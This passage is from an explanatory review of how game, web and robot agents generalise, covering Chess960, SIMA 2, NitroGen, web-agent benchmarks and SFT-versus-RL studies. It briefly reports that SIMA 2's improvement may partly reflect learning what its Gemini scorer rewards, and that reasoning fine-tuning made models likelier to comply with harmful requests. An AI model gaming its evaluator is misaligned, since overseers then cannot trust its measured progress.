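The tournament score counts a win as 1 and a draw as a half. In Chess960 it fell by 25 points, although the rate of legal moves barely changed. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, which made the test easier because the pieces had begun to leave their unusual starting squares by the time the agent took over.

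Judging by Lichess ratings, playing strength barely drops in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues think this is because people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the starting pieces weakens them too. Stockfish, by contrast, searches for a good move in the same way in Chess960 and standard chess.

This explanation is plausible, but the two ratings also come from very different opponents. Humans were the opponents in 14% of the model's rated standard games and 57% of its Chess960 games, and opponents' ratings averaged 1572 and 2041, respectively. Lichess also rates each variant separately. The model's 1571 in Chess960 placed it above 43% of players, while its 1550 in standard chess placed it above 49%. The tournament is better evidence about the model because the same engines played both variants.

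The model's strategy failed most clearly in Horde. It won 31 of 250 games as White and apparently 45 as Black. The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table and overall score of 15% imply that 76 is the total for both sides. The researchers take the better results as Black as a sign that the model coped with the new objective. However, Black won 61% of the games that the engines played against one another, so it seems to be the easier side. The model also received no description of the new objective, and capturing undefended pieces, which is good play in standard chess, happens to be what Black needs in Horde.

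### An earlier result from DeepMind

In 2024, DeepMind researchers had found what looked like a larger drop in Chess960. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, created the dataset that Mészáros and colleagues later filtered. Their main models did not imitate moves by people or by Stockfish. They learned Stockfish's evaluations, estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move, and then played the move with the highest predicted value:

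$$\hat a(s) = \arg\max_{a \in \text{legal moves}} \hat Q(s, a)$$

Here $s$ is the position and $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the predicted chance of winning after move $a$. The program supplied the list of legal moves, so the system's play is a test of its strategy but not of its knowledge of the rules.

A version with 9 million parameters reached a rating of 2054 at standard blitz, a fast form of chess, but only 1539 at Chess960. In both cases it played almost entirely against other programs. If the two ratings were on a single scale, the expected score of the stronger player would be

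$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(2054-1539)/400}} \approx 95\%$$

They are on separate scales, so this gives only a rough idea of the gap. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the change was too great for their models to handle, but they tested only the smallest one on Chess960. In standard chess against programs, their largest model was rated about 250 points higher than their smallest.

The largest model's rating also depended heavily on its opponents. In standard chess, Lichess rated it 2299 when it played mostly programs and 2895 when it played only people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that programs exploit occasional blunders more reliably and that people tend to resign when they are losing badly. This gap of about 600 points makes it risky to read much into a 21-point difference between standard chess and Chess960.

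### SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft

A new video game can have unfamiliar scenery, menus and rules all at once. The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's Gemini-based agent, on tasks in the Viking game ASKA and on 50 types of Minecraft task from the MineDojo benchmark. The Minecraft tasks involved fighting, gathering resources and making things, and each had 15 starting worlds.

SIMA 2 completed tasks from 26 of the 50 types, while SIMA 1 completed only two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up an object next to it, while SIMA 2 could find a campfire and choose the correct buttons in unfamiliar menus. The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 outperformed SIMA 1 by over 10% in each game, apparently meaning percentage points. The count of 26 is a better measure of SIMA 2's range than of its reliability, since an agent might complete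 a task in one starting world and fail in most others.

The researchers also recruited people who played video games but had never played these two. After reading instructions on the controls and basic mechanics, they succeeded on about 32% of first attempts at 25 ASKA tasks and 19% at 16 MineDojo tasks. The SIMA Team think SIMA 2's performance is approaching a newcomer's, but warn against comparing the figures too closely. People often failed because they ran out of time, whereas the agent explored badly. People also learn a game's mechanics within two or three tasks, so the researchers counted only first attempts, which limits the comparison to someone's first few minutes with a game.

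SIMA 2 could also improve through practice in ASKA, without human demonstrations from the game. A Gemini model scored its attempts, and the agent trained on the results. It first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks and eventually passed the threshold for success on all of them. The same Gemini model gave the final scores, so some of the improvement may reflect learning what that model rewards. But in a second experiment, where Gemini also chose the practice tasks, the improved agent got much further in the game when a person told it what to do, and built a shelter within an hour. These results measure adaptation rather than zero-shot performance.

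### Imitation, reinforcement learning and Gemini

SIMA 2 began as Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast version of Gemini. It was first trained to imitate recordings of people playing games. The training data for this stage also included some of Gemini's earlier training material and a few recordings to which a larger Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue. SIMA 2 was then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcomes a program could check.

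Gemini's general knowledge was not enough by itself. Without training on gameplay, Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. The agent therefore learned something essential from the recordings, probably including how to turn an intention into precise mouse and keyboard actions.

Judging by SIMA 1, which learned English only from descriptions of gameplay, imitation without Gemini did not transfer well either. SIMA 2 can follow instructions in French or Chinese, although the gameplay instructions in its training data were all in English. In The Gunk, another game absent from its training, it read the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen and worked out that it should hold down the mouse button to use a suction tool. Both abilities most likely come from Gemini's knowledge of language.

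The contribution of reinforcement learning is unclear because the SIMA Team do not report how an agent trained only by imitation performed in ASKA or MineDojo. SIMA 1 cannot serve as that comparison because it also had a different base model and different training data.

The researchers also measured how game training affected Gemini's other abilities. Its score on a mathematics test was 25.5% lower than the original model's after imitation, and 15.4% lower after reinforcement learning. Science scores ended 19.5% lower and coding scores 8.4% lower. The researchers call these losses modest and say that mixing gameplay with Gemini's earlier training material limited them. Keeping knowledge from earlier training matters for unfamiliar games. Losing such knowledge may have stopped π0.5 from recognising new objects after it was retrained on MESA.

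### NitroGen's gain came after further training

NitroGen (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) learned without language from 40,000 hours of internet videos covering more than 1,000 games. The players in these videos had chosen to display their controller on the screen, with the pressed buttons highlighted. A separate network extracted the button presses and joystick positions from the display, so the researchers had actions for NitroGen to imitate without paying anyone to record demonstrations.

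NitroGen's developers then hid the on-screen controller from the model so that it could not copy the highlighted buttons, a cue as misleading as the brake light in the driving example. They also discarded stretches of video in which the player did little, because training on them made NitroGen predict inaction too often. Cowling's robot arm had a similar problem with idle seconds.

The abstract reports that NitroGen "transfers effectively to unseen games", with a relative improvement of up to 52%. Magne and colleagues withheld one game from the original training, then trained NitroGen further on recordings of that game, so the result is not zero-shot. They compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same recordings with the same computing time. A relative gain of 52% would, for example, raise a success rate from 40% to 61%.

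The 52% gain also applies only to combat in one 3D role-playing game, with 30 hours of recordings. Navigation in that game improved by 25%, and tasks involving mechanics specific to the game improved by 5%. Across tests with different amounts of data, the average gain was 25% for this game and 10% for a second withheld game, whose style was less common in the original videos. Experience of other games therefore helped NitroGen learn a new one, mainly where it required common skills. The researchers do not report how well NitroGen played either withheld game before the further training.

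Without further training, NitroGen completed a substantial share of 30 test tasks in ten games. The paper calls this zero-shot play but does not establish that the games were absent from its training videos. Some of the games generate a new level each time, and NitroGen did about as well in those as in games with fixed levels, which is evidence that it can cope with new layouts. However, with only 15 attempts per game, the test could easily miss a moderate difference between the two kinds of game.

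### Game-TARS and its best attempts

ByteDance's Seed team tested an agent zero-shot in four browser games outside its training data. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes the agent, an image-and-text model trained on more than 20,000 hours of play, as well as web material and recordings of computer use. The games involved racing, jumping, endless running and flying. The agent beat human newcomers at jumping and flying and came fairly close to them in the other two.

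However, these are best scores. The researchers ran the agent at least five times on each game and reported its best result from five, while the human figure is the best score among at least four people. An agent that clears an obstacle in 20% of attempts will clear it at least once in five attempts 67% of the time ($1 - 0.8^5$). Using the best human score as well makes the comparison less one-sided, but best scores are still weak evidence of how the agent or a typical newcomer usually performs. The researchers also paused the games while the agent chose its actions, which matters in games that require quick reactions.

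The agent's results in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, are more informative because they are averages. It outscored GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on almost all of the four maps, and it also did well in MiniWorld, a simple 3D simulator. However, none of those three models had comparable training in playing games, and newer models have since replaced them. The agent's training also included shooting and racing games, so ViZDoom and the racing game were new examples of familiar genres.

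Two of the training methods address shortcuts that imitation encourages. In the recordings, more than 90% of actions repeat the previous one. The researchers therefore gave the $k$-th action in a run of identical actions a weight of $(1/2)^{k-1}$, so the first counts fully, the second half as much and the third a quarter. In a Minecraft experiment, overall accuracy at predicting recorded actions fell from 59% to 47%, but accuracy on steps where the action changed rose from 12% to 39%. Success in combat tasks rose from 14.5% to 22.2%, another case in which play improved while overall prediction got worse.

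The other method randomly reassigned the keys. The instructions might assign forward movement to X in one recording and to W in another. An agent that always presses W to move forward then gets some training examples wrong, so training favours using the instructions. Chen and colleagues used this principle when they paired robot demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements.

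Some evidence also suggests that learning transfers between games. In *Game-TARS*, adding data from other games raised the agent's success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding web material and recordings of other computer tasks raised it to 72%. The training data included Minecraft, so this experiment, like DeepMind's experiment with positioning tasks in the Playroom, measured improvement in a familiar game.

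### What each kind of game can establish

| | Chess | Video games |
|---|---|---|
| Is the situation new? | A program can check every training position | Similar games or footage may have appeared in earlier training |
| What changes? | Researchers can change the pieces, the layout or the goal separately | A new game usually changes many things at once |
| Was the action right? | Legality is exact, and an engine can grade the move | Tests mostly record whether the agent completed a task |
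| What skills does it test? | Choosing a move from a perfect description of the board | Recognising things, exploring and controlling a character as well |

Chess experiments can show that a network learned a rule well enough to apply it to positions it never encountered. They can also show that knowing the rules does not ensure good strategy, since one model made legal moves 96% of the time in Horde and still lost to every engine. A success rate in ASKA cannot separate these abilities, because an agent that fails to build a shelter may have misread the menu, misunderstood the rules or planned badly.

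SIMA 2's results are evidence that an agent can recognise a campfire drawn in a new style and find its way around an unfamiliar menu, which chess results cannot show. But SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, whose training data probably included many pictures of campfires and menus.

Researchers could get more exact evidence from video games by changing one part of a familiar game at a time. For instance, they could keep the scenery and controls but make water harmful, then count how many mistakes an agent makes before it stops walking into the water. Like the map and mode tests, this would show which change the agent can handle. An even simpler test for NitroGen would be to measure its success in a withheld game before giving it any recordings from that game.

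## Do language-model agents trained on recorded actions handle unfamiliar tasks?

Like SIMA 2, most agents that book flights, edit software or look up customer records start as general language models, which developers fine-tune on recordings of people or programs doing the work. The agents predict the next recorded action nearly as well on new websites as on familiar ones. In live tests, however, they often fail at new kinds of tasks on familiar websites.

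### From recordings to text

Developers turn each recorded step into a text-prediction exercise. For a web agent, the prompt contains the goal, the earlier actions and the current page, and the correct answer is the person's next action written as text, such as `click(6)` for the element numbered 6. For a software agent, the prompt might contain an error message and the answer might be a command, while for an agent that uses tools, the answer might be a query to a flight database.

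Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Generate a Click?*, give the standard training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{k} \log p_\theta(w_k \mid w_{<k}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the prompt at step $t$, and $w_k$ is the $k$-th token, or piece of text, in the recorded action. Suppose an action consists of three tokens and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The whole action then has a probability of about 0.41 and a loss of 0.90. Training a model to minimise this loss is behavioural cloning with each action written as a sequence of tokens. People who work on language models call it supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

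As in the tests of robots and games, a website can be absent from the fine-tuning recordings but familiar from pretraining.

### New tasks, new websites and new domains

Web researchers still use the test sets from *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023). Deng and colleagues paid people to think of tasks on 137 popular websites and record themselves doing them, with an average of 7.3 actions per task. They used 1,009 of the 2,350 tasks for training and divided the rest into three groups:

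| Test set | What is new | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | The task, on a familiar website | 252 |
| Cross-website | The website, in a familiar domain such as travel or shopping | 177 |
| Cross-domain | Every website in two broad domains, information and services | 912 |

The table gives each model's percentage of correct steps. A step counts as correct if the model chooses the right element and the right operation, including any text to be entered. The figures for CogAgent, an open image-and-text model, and for OpenAI's GPT-4o come from *AdaptAgent* (2024).

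| Model | Fine-tuned on Mind2Web? | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL (2023) | Yes | 52.0 | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | No | 17.4 | 16.2 | 18.6 |
| CogAgent (2024) | No | 25.1 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| CogAgent (2024) | Yes | 54.4 | 47.1 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | No | 56.3 | 49.9 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (2026) | Yes, with other data | 50.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 |

The studies prepared the pages differently, so the scores are best compared within each row. In 2023, the fine-tuned Flan-T5 lost 13 points on new websites, while GPT-3.5 lost only one. This suggests that Flan-T5 depended on having seen the website before. In 2024, the fine-tuned CogAgent lost 7 points, but GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned on Mind2Web, lost 6. Most of CogAgent's drop is therefore probably because the new websites were harder, rather than because they were unfamiliar.

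The two rows for CogAgent show that fine-tuning on the recordings raised its score by 29 points on new tasks, 26 on new websites and 32 in new domains. If CogAgent had mainly memorised particular websites, it should have gained much less in domains that the recordings left out.

Qwen3-VL, the open model that Gan and colleagues fine-tuned, shows a similar pattern, but less than 4% of its training steps came from Mind2Web. The rest came from four other datasets, which may include websites that Mind2Web classes as new. The *Mano Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent whose fine-tuning data was 70% automatically collected recordings, 20% manual recordings and 10% open-source data. With mixtures like these, a test website is new only if the developers have removed it from every source.

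The names of the test sets can mislead in another way. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) tested an agent that builds up a memory of past tasks, and the main experiment used the same Mind2Web tasks to build the memory and to test the agent. The paper warns that "cross-website" in its results does not mean that the tasks were held out.

Some errors on new websites came more from the form in which the model had to answer than from the page itself. Gan and colleagues added small networks that took the model's internal activity as input and chose an action directly when their confidence was high. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, this raised accuracy on drop-down menus at new websites from 14.8% to 39.8%, although there were only 72 such steps. The added networks' task was easier because they chose only among the options of the selected menu, while the language model had to match menus to options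 and copy out the text.

### From recorded pages to live websites

All of these scores come from recorded pages, so an early mistake never changes the later pages. Even Mind2Web's whole-task score only measures whether the model predicted every recorded step. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) describes a closed-loop successor, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Another language model judges success from the agent's actions and screenshots.

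Gan and colleagues ran a live test on WebArena, a benchmark of working websites that researchers can reset between trials. They trained their models further on recordings of 115 WebArena tasks, then tested them on 174 others. Forty-seven of the test tasks used the same template as a training task, such as adding a product to a wish list, but with different details.

| Model | Familiar template | New template |
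|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 34.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 33.3% | 6.3% |

The models had trained on recordings from WebArena's websites in both cases, so a familiar website was little help with an unfamiliar task. The new templates may also have been harder. Comparing the two groups of templates using a model trained without the WebArena recordings would help show how much difficulty contributed to the gap. But the gap is much larger than any drop in the Mind2Web table, and the added networks improved success only on familiar templates.

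### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

Agents could fail on new tasks because the recordings they learn from cover too narrow a range of tasks, or because imitation is a poor way to learn general rules. Chu, Zhai and colleagues argued for the second explanation in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

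One task is a card game in which the model receives four cards and has to combine their values to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt includes the new rule. The other task is navigation through real street views. The model gives compass directions such as "northeast" in training but has to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test.

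Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computing. These are the results under the new rules, as the percentage of card games solved or of navigation steps correct:

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
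| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL's gains in the card game were small, and the model still failed most games. The damage from SFT is more striking. The starting model could already give relative directions, but SFT on compass directions almost eliminated this ability.

The researchers also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. RL training on black cards raised success with red ones from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. RL training in New York raised success on routes around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. The worldwide benchmark has only 18 routes, so the decline with SFT was from three successful routes to two.

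### Varied prompts and written reasoning

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor generalisation to the training data. If the jack is worth 10 in every training example, a model can fit the data without using the sentence that states the jack's value. The robot policies that tied an instruction to one movement learned a similar shortcut.

They tested this explanation with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After ordinary SFT, models solved almost no Sokoban puzzles when the prompt renamed the commands, for example by using 1 for "up". When the researchers kept the renamed commands in the prompt but scored answers by the old ones, success returned to 93% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new names.

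Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. They replaced the command names with random words in each training example, so that the model had to use the names in the prompt. They also added written reasoning before each answer. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Training | Familiar Sokoban | Renamed commands | Two boxes instead of one | Cards with face values 11 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 98% | 0% | 35% | 6% |
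| Varied prompts | 91% | 88% | 33% | 7% |
| Reasoning | 100% | 58% | 57% | 86% |
| Varied prompts and reasoning | 100% | 98% | 58% | 89% |
| RL | 90% | 67% | 36% | 80% |

Varied prompts and reasoning helped with different problems. Varied prompts almost eliminated the failures on renamed commands but barely improved results in the last column, which uses Chu and colleagues' own test rule. That rule requires sums with unfamiliar values, and reasoning did improve those results. When the face cards counted as 5, a familiar number, varied prompts alone raised success from 23% to 71%.

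Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, add that some experiments stop training too early. They trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B had improved little at coding and science questions and become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score on a difficult science test had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% and its coding score from 37.5% to 55.1%. Training on the same answers without the long reasoning produced much smaller gains. Weaker models benefited less and tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its useful steps. Training also made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

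Longer training probably would not have helped Chu and colleagues' models, however. When Lin and colleagues repeated that experiment, success under new instructions typically rose briefly and then collapsed as training continued. With a fixed prompt, more training reinforces the model's tendency to ignore the rule.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, attribute the problem to how the SFT loss weights its examples. The gradient of $-\log p$ is $-\nabla p / p$, so a token with probability 0.01 has its gradient multiplied by 100, and one with probability 0.5 by only 2. They multiply each token's loss by its probability, which cancels this factor, and report better results in mathematics and coding. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) keeps the usual loss and filters the training examples instead.

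### Did the two sides compare like with like?

Chu and colleagues gave RL some advantages over SFT. During training, their RL model could try a card problem up to five times, with a message after each failure, while the SFT model learned only from single correct answers. The test also allowed repeated attempts. RL improved performance under the new rule by only 0.5 points when training allowed one attempt per problem, compared with 6 points when it allowed ten.

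The researchers also tried SFT on records that included mistakes and failure messages, but the model still did badly under the new rule. They concluded that the cause was SFT itself, not its data. But the face cards had the same value throughout these records, so the experiment does not answer Lin and colleagues' objection.

Lin and colleagues' comparison has its own problems. The written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on each task, keeping only its correct answers. Their best SFT models were therefore imitating an RL-trained model, so the result cannot show that RL is unnecessary. They also compared only one version of RL, and they list varied prompts as an addition only to SFT. In Sokoban, they rewarded the RL model for matching the expert's move rather than for solving the puzzle. The Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of familiar puzzles,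 so it is a weak baseline. They also chose which version of each model to report by its average score on the tests themselves.

The fairest comparison in their table is between RL and SFT with reasoning but without varied prompts. RL did better with renamed commands (67% against 58%), while SFT did better with the new card values (86% against 80%) and with two boxes (57% against 36%). Chu and colleagues' result still holds for SFT on short answers with one fixed rule, where RL preserves much more of the model's ability to follow new instructions, but it does not establish a general limit on imitation.

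### Finding reasons for an expert's actions

Many experts provide no reasoning to imitate. A poker program, for example, calculates how often to fold, call or raise but gives no explanation. In *LeAct*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce explanations for such actions and learn from the useful ones.

In each situation $x$, their Qwen3-8B model received a rough description of the expert's choice $y$ and wrote eight possible explanations. The researchers scored each explanation $z$ by how much it raised the model's own probability of making that choice:

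$$\Delta(z) = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

An explanation that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 1.1. The researchers kept up to two explanations with positive scores. They then fine-tuned the model to write the explanation followed by the expert's choice, and repeated the process for three rounds. A stronger language model supplied the examples for the initial training.

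The method was tested on held-out situations in two simplified poker games and on a simulated block-building benchmark. The poker columns show how far the method's probabilities diverge from the expert's, where 0 is a perfect match. The last column shows the share of cubes in the right place.

| Training | Flop Hold'em, random hold-out | Leduc Hold'em, new card ranks | Building tasks without a successful demonstration |
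|---|---|---|---|
| Initial examples only | 0.0321 | 2.462 | 48% |
| Expert's actions only | 0.0145 | 2.110 | 40% |
| Model's own reasoning, filtered by its answers | 0.0053 | 2.071 | 44% |
| LeAct | 0.0019 | 0.716 | 58% |

Flop Hold'em has about a billion possible situations, and training used about 80,000, so simple recall can't explain performance on the randomly held-out situations. But these come from the same range as the training situations, and many are easy, such as folding a weak hand. When the two models played each other, LeAct beat the one trained only on actions by 0.06 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand, with a standard error of 0.013.

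In the harder test, agents trained on the ranks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 were tested on 3, 5, 7, 9 and the jack. LeAct's error was about a third of the other methods', but still 19 times the 0.037 it reached when no ranks were held out. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method "reduces catastrophic generalisation failure rather than achieving clean transfer". It failed to transfer cleanly even though four of the five new ranks lie between two familiar ones. Qwen3-8B had almost certainly learned the order of playing cards in pretraining, but the fine-tuned model did not use that knowledge reliably.

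The building result is encouraging because none of the demonstrations solved these 20 tasks, although an agent can place more cubes correctly without finishing a structure. On the tasks that did have successful demonstrations, LeAct performed worst of the four methods on single attempts, and it led only when the researchers counted the best of 64 attempts.

Written reasoning does not help every agent. On a set of small web tasks, Gan and colleagues' model succeeded 49.9% of the time when trained to write a thought before each action and 53.9% of the time when trained without thoughts. For 43% of the training steps, the thought was an explanation written with the correct action already known. In LeAct, Yang and colleagues also start from such explanations but discard those that do not help to predict the action. When they selected explanations at random instead, the results were worse.

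### Training on correct actions only

Recordings of successful work show an agent what to do but not which tempting alternatives to avoid. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, argue that imitation therefore does not teach an agent to tell good actions from bad ones. This is only partly true, because making the expert's action more likely lowers the total probability of the alternatives. But the training loss does not distinguish harmless detours from purchases above the customer's price limit.

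One method adds a training stage before imitation. At each recorded step, the researchers sampled another action from the untrained agent and discarded it if it matched the expert's. They then gave the model both actions in random order, had it reason about them, and rewarded it for choosing the expert's. The method assumes the expert's action is better, but the alternative may sometimes be just as good.

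They tested the method on several benchmarks, including ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks with separate sets of familiar and unfamiliar test cases. The figures are average success rates over three runs:

| Training | Qwen3-8B, familiar | Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar | Olmo-3-7B, familiar | Olmo-3-7B, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 85.7% | 79.9% | 62.6% | 57.0% |
| Comparison, then imitation | 89.8% | 83.6% | 74.5% | 67.4% |
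| Imitation, then RL | 94.3% | 90.8% | 81.7% | 77.1% |
| Comparison, imitation, then RL | 96.2% | 91.5% | 87.1% | 83.8% |

Training the agents to compare actions before imitation training raised success in unfamiliar cases by 4 points for Qwen and 10 for Olmo, although results varied considerably between runs. Success in familiar cases rose by about as much, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases did not shrink. The method seems to have made the agents more competent in general rather than less sensitive to novelty. Reinforcement learning after imitation training narrowed the gap and produced larger gains in unfamiliar cases.

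Extra training time does not explain the benefit, because a second round of imitation left Qwen's success in unfamiliar cases at 79.1%. Rewarding the model's choice of action may not be essential. When the researchers taught that choice with SFT instead, then continued with imitation and RL, the model reached 92.8% in unfamiliar cases, slightly above the 91.5% for their own method.

Expert recordings, like the robot demonstrations, rarely show how to recover from a mistake. One recorded failure fits this argument well. An agent trained by imitation repeated a failed command until the episode ended, while the agent with the full training worked out the cause and corrected it.

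Imitation training on ALFWorld's household tasks also damaged unrelated knowledge. Qwen3-8B's score on the science test that Ren and colleagues used fell from 51.5% to 44.6%. After the comparison stage alone, the score was 53.4%.

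## What does passing or failing a generalisation test show about competence?

When a kitchen robot puts a blue mug on the shelf, its designers know that it succeeded once, but they usually want to know more, such as whether it will succeed with other blue mugs. A robot can pass a test by repeating a movement that happens to work, or fail because somebody has moved the camera.

### Competence and performance

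Linguists and psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, which is the underlying knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But in experiments, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, but their poor motor control hides this expectation.

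Failure is stronger evidence that an agent lacks competence if it persists after researchers remove an obstacle to performance. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to talk, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

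It is more practical to define a policy's competence as an ability that holds across a stated range of conditions, because a test can sample those conditions. Performance is what happened on given trials, such as "The robot shelved the blue mug in eight of ten attempts." A claim of competence would be "It can shelve any mug in this kitchen, in daylight, at least 90% of the time." Without the range and the rate, that claim would be too vague for any trial to contradict. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test cases, and calls a single failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum probability of success, so that a lucky guess does not count.

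Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed when it "tried" to. A model tries to do X, in their sense, if being directed at X is the best explanation of its output, which does not require it to have a will. They suggest checking this by changing the input to see whether the output changes when something relevant to X changes and stays the same when something irrelevant does. If a robot is reaching for a mug, for example, moving the mug should change where it reaches, but changing the tablecloth should not. Chen and colleagues used both kinds of change, counterfactual and nuisance, on robot policies. A benchmark with only nuisance changes does not test whether a policy responds to relevant changes.

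The account can be too lenient. Suppose a robot receives 100 requests for a teapot. It reaches for a mug in 90 of them and tries to fetch the teapot in the other ten, succeeding in nine. If evaluators count only the attempts to fetch the teapot, its success rate is 90%, although it fulfils only 9% of the requests. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries in only a narrow range of cases. Both figures are worth reporting, because together they show that the robot can fetch the teapot but seldom tries to.

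### How much should a pass change anyone's mind?

A pass supports one explanation only as far as rival explanations predicted failure. Suppose the two candidates are that a policy recombines what it learned and that it replays recorded behaviour. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(\text{recombining} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{replaying} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{recombining})}{P(\text{replaying})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{recombining})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{replaying})}$$

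The last fraction is the amount by which the result shifts the odds. On an easy test, a recombining policy might succeed 90% of the time and a replaying one 82%. Ten straight successes then shift the odds by

$$\left(\frac{0.90}{0.82}\right)^{10} \approx 2.5$$

Someone who began with even odds should now put the probability of recombination at about 72%. If the policy had failed once in the ten trials, the shift would have been only 1.3.

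On a harder test, the rates might be 60% and 5%. A single success then multiplies the odds in favour of recombination by 0.60/0.05 = 12, which raises a probability of 50% to 92%. It would take 27 straight successes on the easy test to do the same. Even a success followed by a failure on the harder test leaves the odds at about five to one in favour of recombination. A test that a good policy often fails can therefore be far more informative than one it almost always passes.

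Running a retrieval policy on the same test gives an estimate of the pass rate for replay. On LIBERO that rate was 91.7%, so a pass there can be only weak evidence of recombination. The pass rate for recombination is harder to estimate, because nobody has a policy known to work only that way. The calculation also assumes independent trials, but ten attempts with one mug in one place are closer to a single trial.

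There may also be more than two explanations. If the training data accidentally included a recording of the test, the policy might succeed 95% of the time on the harder test. A success would then favour accidental inclusion over recombination by about 1.6 to 1.

Harding and Sharadin illustrate the problem with Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have memorised the label of every vase in the test, or be picking out the most worn vases, which happen to be the forgeries. Retesting him on the same vases would not reveal either method, but a vase he has never seen would show whether he was relying on memory, and a badly worn genuine one would show whether he was judging by wear.

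A test may also require a robot to generalise for only a small part of the task. Gavenski and colleagues point out that an agent starting from an unfamiliar state may reach familiar territory and then rely on memory. If only the mug's starting position is new, the robot has to reach somewhere new for a second or two, and can then carry and place the mug just as in the recordings. Its success is then evidence mainly about how well it generalises the reach.

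### What a pass leaves open

Coping with one kind of change does not imply coping with another. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, tested three VLAs on the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. These are their success rates on the Spatial suite:

| Change | π0.5 | VLANeXt | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 99.2% | 97.8% |
| Lighting | 98.6% | 97.4% | 91.1% |
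| Wording of the instruction | 90.8% | 75.1% | 87.6% |
| Arm's starting pose | 84.9% | 61.6% | 21.1% |
| Camera angle | 69.7% | 68.0% | 43.4% |

Testing π0.5 only with new lighting would not reveal its 29-point drop with new camera angles. Testers also can't infer one model's weaknesses from another's. OpenVLA-OFT coped better than VLANeXt with reworded instructions but far worse with new starting poses. The effect of a factor also depends on the task. Noisy images lowered π0.5's success by about 6 points on the Spatial suite and 18 on the suite of longer tasks.

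Passing a generalisation test does not show how a policy produced its behaviour, because policies that work differently can behave identically in every trial anyone runs. Chen and colleagues use "retrieval-like" to describe robot behaviour that matches a demonstration, and make no claim about the mechanism.

Evidence from inside the network can narrow the possibilities. Chen and colleagues took 45 cases in which π0.5 had responded to a new instruction by carrying out the wrong demonstrated task. They compared its internal state with the states that the ten demonstrated instructions produced for the same image. In 34 cases, the closest match came from the instruction for the task the robot carried out. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 cases. The internal state therefore contained information about the robot's choice that the wording alone did not. This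 is only a correlation, but replacing the state also redirected the arm in both π0.5 and GR00T, so the state influences the choice.

### Success that hides worse movement

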